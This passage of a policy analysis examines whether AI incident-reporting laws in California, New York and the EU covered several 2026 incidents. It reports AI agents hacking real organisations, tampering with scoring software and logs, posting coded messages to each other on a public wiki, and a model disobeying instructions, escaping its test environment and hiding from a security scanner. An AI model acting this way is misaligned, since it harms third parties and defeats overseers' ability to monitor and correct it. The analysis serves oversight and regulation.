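On 23 July Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity evaluations and, prompted by OpenAI's announcement, began reviewing 141,006 past runs, according to TechTimes' *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. On 30 July Anthropic publicly disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. It had already told the Commission.

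At least twelve weeks passed between the first breach and the start of the review. Anthropic already had the evidence in its stored runs, but it searched them only after a competitor's embarrassing incident had shown what to look for.

#### The Medicare portal and the German wiki

An incident involving an OpenAI agent occurred on 18 June on the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. Because that interval is counted from the incident, it does not show how long OpenAI knew before telling the government.

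Outsiders uncovered another OpenAI incident from the same period. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a dormant German website for software developers, to post messages for one another. Four researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, more than two months after the activity ended. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, reports that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

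#### The long-horizon model

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the best example of trouble in ordinary internal use. OpenAI had given a limited group of staff access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods. Those staff and OpenAI's monitoring found behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored access. It published the post on 20 July, several weeks after staff had resumed using the model. The post does not give the date of the pause or say whether OpenAI told a regulator.

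In one example, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but it also uploaded them to a public coding competition. Other competitors saw the entry before OpenAI closed it, and six later record-setting entries credited it. Outsiders therefore had direct evidence of the incident and even used it in their own work, but they had no way to know that the model had disobeyed an instruction and left its test environment.

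That example arose in an internal evaluation, although the post presents it as a lesson of internal use. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's breaches also happened during evaluations, and the first signs at OpenAI came from training. Most of what the public learned in 2026 about unsafe behaviour inside AI companies therefore came from training and testing, the activities that the AI Act is least certain to cover.

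### Whether California should have received reports

California officials concluded that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" in the law, Mission Local reports. Anthropic's breaches and a similar incident at Meta did not trigger the law either, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico.

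Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a more hesitant conclusion in July. Only the item on models that deceive their developer could apply, because the other three require actual harm. Arnold and Llerena split it into three elements:

- **Deception.** The agents had got round OpenAI's restrictions to obtain test answers, but they might simply have been using every means available. Public reports did not yet show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
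- **No test designed to elicit the behaviour.** This was arguably satisfied. OpenAI was testing hacking ability in a sealed environment, and had not set out to see whether its agents would attack a real company.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This was the hardest to satisfy, since the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

The evidence of deception became stronger after they wrote. Greenblatt's summary describes agents working for days to make the test's scoring software accept cheating, and trying to tamper with logs. Tampering with the developer's own logs is hard to describe as anything but subverting its monitoring. But Snow spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published, and the office held to its position afterwards, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

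The catastrophic-risk element still gives that position fair, though not conclusive, support. The agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, and SB 53 lists both as dangerous behaviour. But they came nowhere near its threshold for harm, so somebody would have to judge that the attack made harm on that scale more likely. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, which suggests it took the danger seriously, but a company might do the same over a much smaller risk.

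A report about the July attack would have come too late to help. If OpenAI discovered a reportable incident on 20 July, both reporting deadlines would have fallen after the public announcement: New York's 72-hour deadline on 23 July, and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August, two weeks after the announcement.

OpenAI's responders found the takeover of the internal server on 5 July. If it had been reportable, New York's deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the first break-in at Hugging Face, and California's on 20 July, after it. To prevent the break-in, an official who received a report on New York's deadline would have had to understand it and act within three days. The same objections about deception and catastrophic risk would also have applied to the takeover, with less harm to cite in response.

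The case for treating Anthropic's breaches as reportable is weaker, because misconfigured evaluations suggest that the company set up its tests badly rather than that a model deceived it. Unless somebody was hurt, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare incident to California only if the agent had used deception and shown a materially increased catastrophic risk. Neither state's law would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government merely because the government owned the portal.

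It is unclear whether the long-horizon model's behavior counts as deceiving a developer. In one case the model hid something from a security scanner, but it openly described the steps it took to do so, both to the user and in its reasoning. Even if that is deception, OpenAI could easily have argued that it did not materially increase the risk of catastrophe.

SB 53's internal-use summary fits this model better. OpenAI had found new kinds of failure, changed the model and its safeguards, and decided that staff could use it again. If that work included an assessment of catastrophic risk, OpenAI should have sent a summary of it to Cal OES on the company's next due date. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did. OpenAI described the use as "limited", which would also help it argue that the model had never been in extensive internal use and so needed no formal review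 beforehand.

California Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He wrote both bills, so he is not a neutral judge, but SB 1047 would at least have required the companies to undergo outside audits every year. Fortune (2026) reported that about a month after the attack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53.

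### Whether the EU's reporting duty applied

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this duty probably didn't cover the attack, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the duty did cover it, but warn that it may not cover future attacks.

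The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) notes that the legal consequences are unclear when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. OpenAI did not intend a real-world test, but its model affected Hugging Face's systems.

GPT-5.6 Sol offers the easiest way around this difficulty. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Europe cannot defend itself with AI models it does not own* points out that the model was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had reporting duties for it. The version in the test had fewer safeguards, but the Commission's guidelines normally treat an altered version of a released model as the same model. Agents running on Sol took part in the attack, and OpenAI could hardly have explained their part sensibly without describing the rest of the attack.

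The research model is harder to bring within the Act, and OpenAI's description of it has changed. In July the company called it a "pre-release model", according to KQED, which suggests a product on its way to market. The August report describes it as an internal-only prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Under the Commission's reading, duties during development depend on whether a provider intends to sell the model, so the later description suits the company better, though it may also be more accurate. Pennsylvania's attorney general described the model differently again, announcing in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July.

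The German wiki raises a different problem, because nobody has shown that it caused measurable harm. TNW observes that the Code of Practice sets no obvious deadline for reporting unintended model behavior that has no concrete consequence. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on what counts as a serious incident, but it covers only high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models.

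OpenAI nevertheless filed a report about the wiki. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed this on 7 September but would not disclose when it had arrived, according to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the standard of "without undue delay". If it filed only after the researchers had published, the AI Office learned nothing through the reporting duty that it could not have read in the news.

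A week and a half later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier's confirmation is better evidence, since his office received the report. Euractiv's main finding, which the Commission confirmed to it, was about another incident. On 11 September, security researchers had revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The AI Office knew about this and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

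Euractiv plausibly infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, but a company that honestly believed its agents had done nothing harmful would also have filed no report. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Companies therefore have less to fear from over-reporting than they might think.

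Anthropic's breaches are a stronger case for a duty to report, at least for any model involved that was on sale in the EU. Anthropic said the models involved included Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model. Breaking into three organisations looks like a cybersecurity breach, which the Code requires a company to report within five days of becoming aware of it. Anthropic went public seven days after starting its review and told the Commission earlier, so it may well have met the deadline, even though the first breach had happened months before.

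The long-horizon model probably fell outside the duty because its known failures caused no serious harm and its legal status before release was as uncertain as that of any other internal model. The Medicare incident is hard to classify without knowing which model the agent used and what damage it did, if any.

The Commission took a harder public line in September. Regnier told journalists on the 11th that it was "high time" for providers to get their house in order, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. The threat would give a company reason to worry about Sol, but it would mean little for a research model that OpenAI had never sold and had already shut down.

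### What the AI Office could have found earlier

None of these incidents began after 2 August, so the AI Office could not have used its powers to catch them at the start. But suppose the powers had been in force since the spring.

In the case of the Hugging Face attack, a Commission request in June for every known containment failure would have covered what OpenAI's team saw in May. But the lawyers answering it would have had to find that team, which the company's own incident leaders had not done by July. The answer would have been much easier to compile after 5 July, because responders had opened a formal security incident and preserved the server's storage. The break-in came six days later, too soon for any official to draft a request, wait for an answer and understand it. The Commission would have needed a standing requirement for companies to report such events.

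An evaluation might have revealed only part of the risk. Testers working with Sol in the AI Office's own secure environment might have found that it was skilled at hacking and reluctant to give up, but they would not have found that a server in OpenAI's research network was vulnerable. They would have had to ask for access to the company's infrastructure to discover that, and even then OpenAI could have disputed any test of the research model.

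Anthropic's breaches are a stronger argument for asking companies questions. Anthropic did not know about them, so in May it might have honestly answered that nothing had happened. But a request that named the risk and required Anthropic to check whether any evaluation had reached real systems could have started the review two months sooner. OpenAI's announcement had more or less the same effect, though unintentionally.

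Discovering the agents' posts on the German wiki required no legal powers, because the site was public. The agents posted there for seven weeks under their maker's name. The AI Office's right to monitor providers would easily have covered reading the posts, but there was no reason to visit a dormant German wiki, and the four researchers who visited it were not officials.

The Australian government still did not know about the Medicare incident when the EU's powers began. The Commission had sent its first requests by 26 August, including a question about containment, and Australia learned of the incident about two weeks later. The Commission has not published OpenAI's answers, so there is no public evidence that the request led to Australia finding out.

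A request for information would probably have revealed the long-horizon model's failures. OpenAI knew about them, and had paused access and written new tests in response. The AI Office would only have needed to ask whether any internal model had been suspended for safety reasons, provided it could tie the question to a duty covering the model. An evaluation would have been much less likely to reveal the failures, because OpenAI's own tests had missed them.

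All this assumes that the AI Office's staff had time to send the questions and read the answers. According to Agence Europe, Commission Vice-President Virkkunen told the European Parliament earlier in 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Those 40 could put a few questions to ten companies every quarter, but they could not go through files like Anthropic's 141,006 evaluation runs.

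### Anthropic's figures on automated research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The share that Claude "leads", meaning that it takes charge of a piece of work under human supervision, rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. It found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI.

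The two findings can both be true. If the 26 per cent share measured working time, Claude finished everything it led instantly, and nothing else changed, research would take 74 per cent of the original time and so go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude's help with work that people lead would raise that figure, and time spent checking Claude's work would lower it. The share is therefore compatible with anything from a modest gain to METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

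The increase is more striking than the level. Going from 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months at a steady rate of growth would mean doubling roughly every five and a half weeks. That rate can't continue for another three months, because the share would pass 100 per cent. But at the same rate, a regulator who had looked in February and again in May would have seen the share rise only from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent, and might reasonably have turned to something else.

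The use of Claude as a rater is the obvious weakness. Models may give other models too much or too little credit. If Anthropic used different versions of Claude to rate the February and August work, part of the rise could come from the change of rater. Somebody outside the company could check this with little effort by having people re-rate a random sample of tasks from both months.

### What the laws required Anthropic to report

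In those six months SB 53 would normally have required two internal-use summaries. Anthropic had assessed the risks of automated research by May, when METR reviewed the assessment and found its argument inadequate. If the assessment addressed catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, Cal OES should have received a summary. SB 53 did not require the summary to state what share of the research Claude led.

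No incident report would have been due, because the rise from 1 to 26 per cent was not an incident. Anthropic would have had to publish any material change to its framework, but a company can automate a quarter of its research without changing its framework. If the RAISE Act had been in force, it would have added nothing unless New York's new office had made a rule requiring such figures.

The EU would have received somewhat more. The Code of Practice would have required Anthropic to describe in its Model Reports how it used its models to develop others, and to update the reports on its most capable models at least once in the six months. An official who compared a February description with an August one might have noticed that Claude had moved from helping with experiments to leading them, though Anthropic would not have had to give a percentage.

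From 2 August the AI Office could have asked for much more, though only the last month of the period fell under its powers. A useful request would have covered:

- the share of work that Claude led in each month since February, divided by type of work;
- the instructions that Anthropic gave to the rating models, and which version rated each month;
- a random sample of the rated tasks, with the logs, for the office's own experts to rate;
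- what Claude could do without approval when leading a task; and
- how much of its work each human supervisor had to check.

The last two items clearly relate to Anthropic's duty to manage systemic risk, because they concern oversight. The office could justify the first three by arguing that it needed them to judge whether supervision was keeping up with the work. It would also have had to know that such figures could exist. Anthropic published the index in September and may have calculated the earlier values retrospectively, so in May it might have had only the records needed to calculate a percentage.

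Anthropic volunteered the index, so neither the AI Office nor California can claim to have detected the change it describes.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the company's research priorities.

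The AI Office could check this claim by giving the system research tasks lasting a few days and seeing how many it completed. It could not check Anthropic's index this way, because the index measures how the company uses Claude. The office would first need a legal right to test the model that OpenAI's system runs on. Getting that right should not be difficult if OpenAI sells the model in Europe.

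Reaching the goal did not by itself require OpenAI to file anything with California. If OpenAI's published framework ties particular safeguards to a level of research automation, SB 53 would require the company to apply them, and the attorney general could subpoena the measurements behind its claim to check whether it had reached that level. New York could do the same once the RAISE Act is in force. In either state, OpenAI would already have announced the automation that the regulator was trying to detect.

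### The cases against the four conditions

Entries marked "established" rest on a law's text, a company's disclosure or an official's statement. Those marked "inferred" are judgements drawn from them.

| Case | Did the law reach it? | Was there a reason to look? | Was there evidence the company did not select? | Could anyone have read it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | SB 53 covers internal models, but Cal OES found no duty to report (established). The AI Act covers Sol's part (inferred) | Not publicly until 16 July (established) | Hugging Face's own findings (established) | No, the attack ended on 13 July (established) |
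| Medicare portal | Depends on the model and the harm (inferred) | None for regulators before 10 September (inferred) | Perhaps the portal's records (inferred) | No, 84 days passed before the government heard (established) |
| Anthropic's breaches | SB 53 was not triggered (established). The AI Act covers models on sale in the EU (inferred) | OpenAI's announcement on 21 July (inferred) | Perhaps records at the three organisations (inferred) | Not before the breaches, which began in April (established) |
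| Long-horizon model | SB 53 covers internal use (established). The AI Act's reach is doubtful (inferred) | None that an outsider would recognise (inferred) | One public upload (established) | Only by asking OpenAI during the pause (inferred) |
| German wiki | OpenAI filed an EU report (established), but whether it had to is unclear (inferred) | The researchers' findings (established) | The wiki's public edits (established) | Possible from May, if anyone had looked (inferred) |
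| Anthropic's automated research | SB 53 reaches it only through risk assessments (inferred). The AI Office could ask from 2 August (inferred) | Anthropic's own public statements (established) | METR's later work, which depended on Anthropic's consent (established) | Yes, with comparable figures every few months (inferred) |
| OpenAI's research intern | No filing was due for reaching the goal (inferred). The AI Office could test a model on sale in the EU (inferred) | OpenAI's announcement (established) | None published, but an evaluation could supply it (inferred) | Only after the announcement (inferred) |
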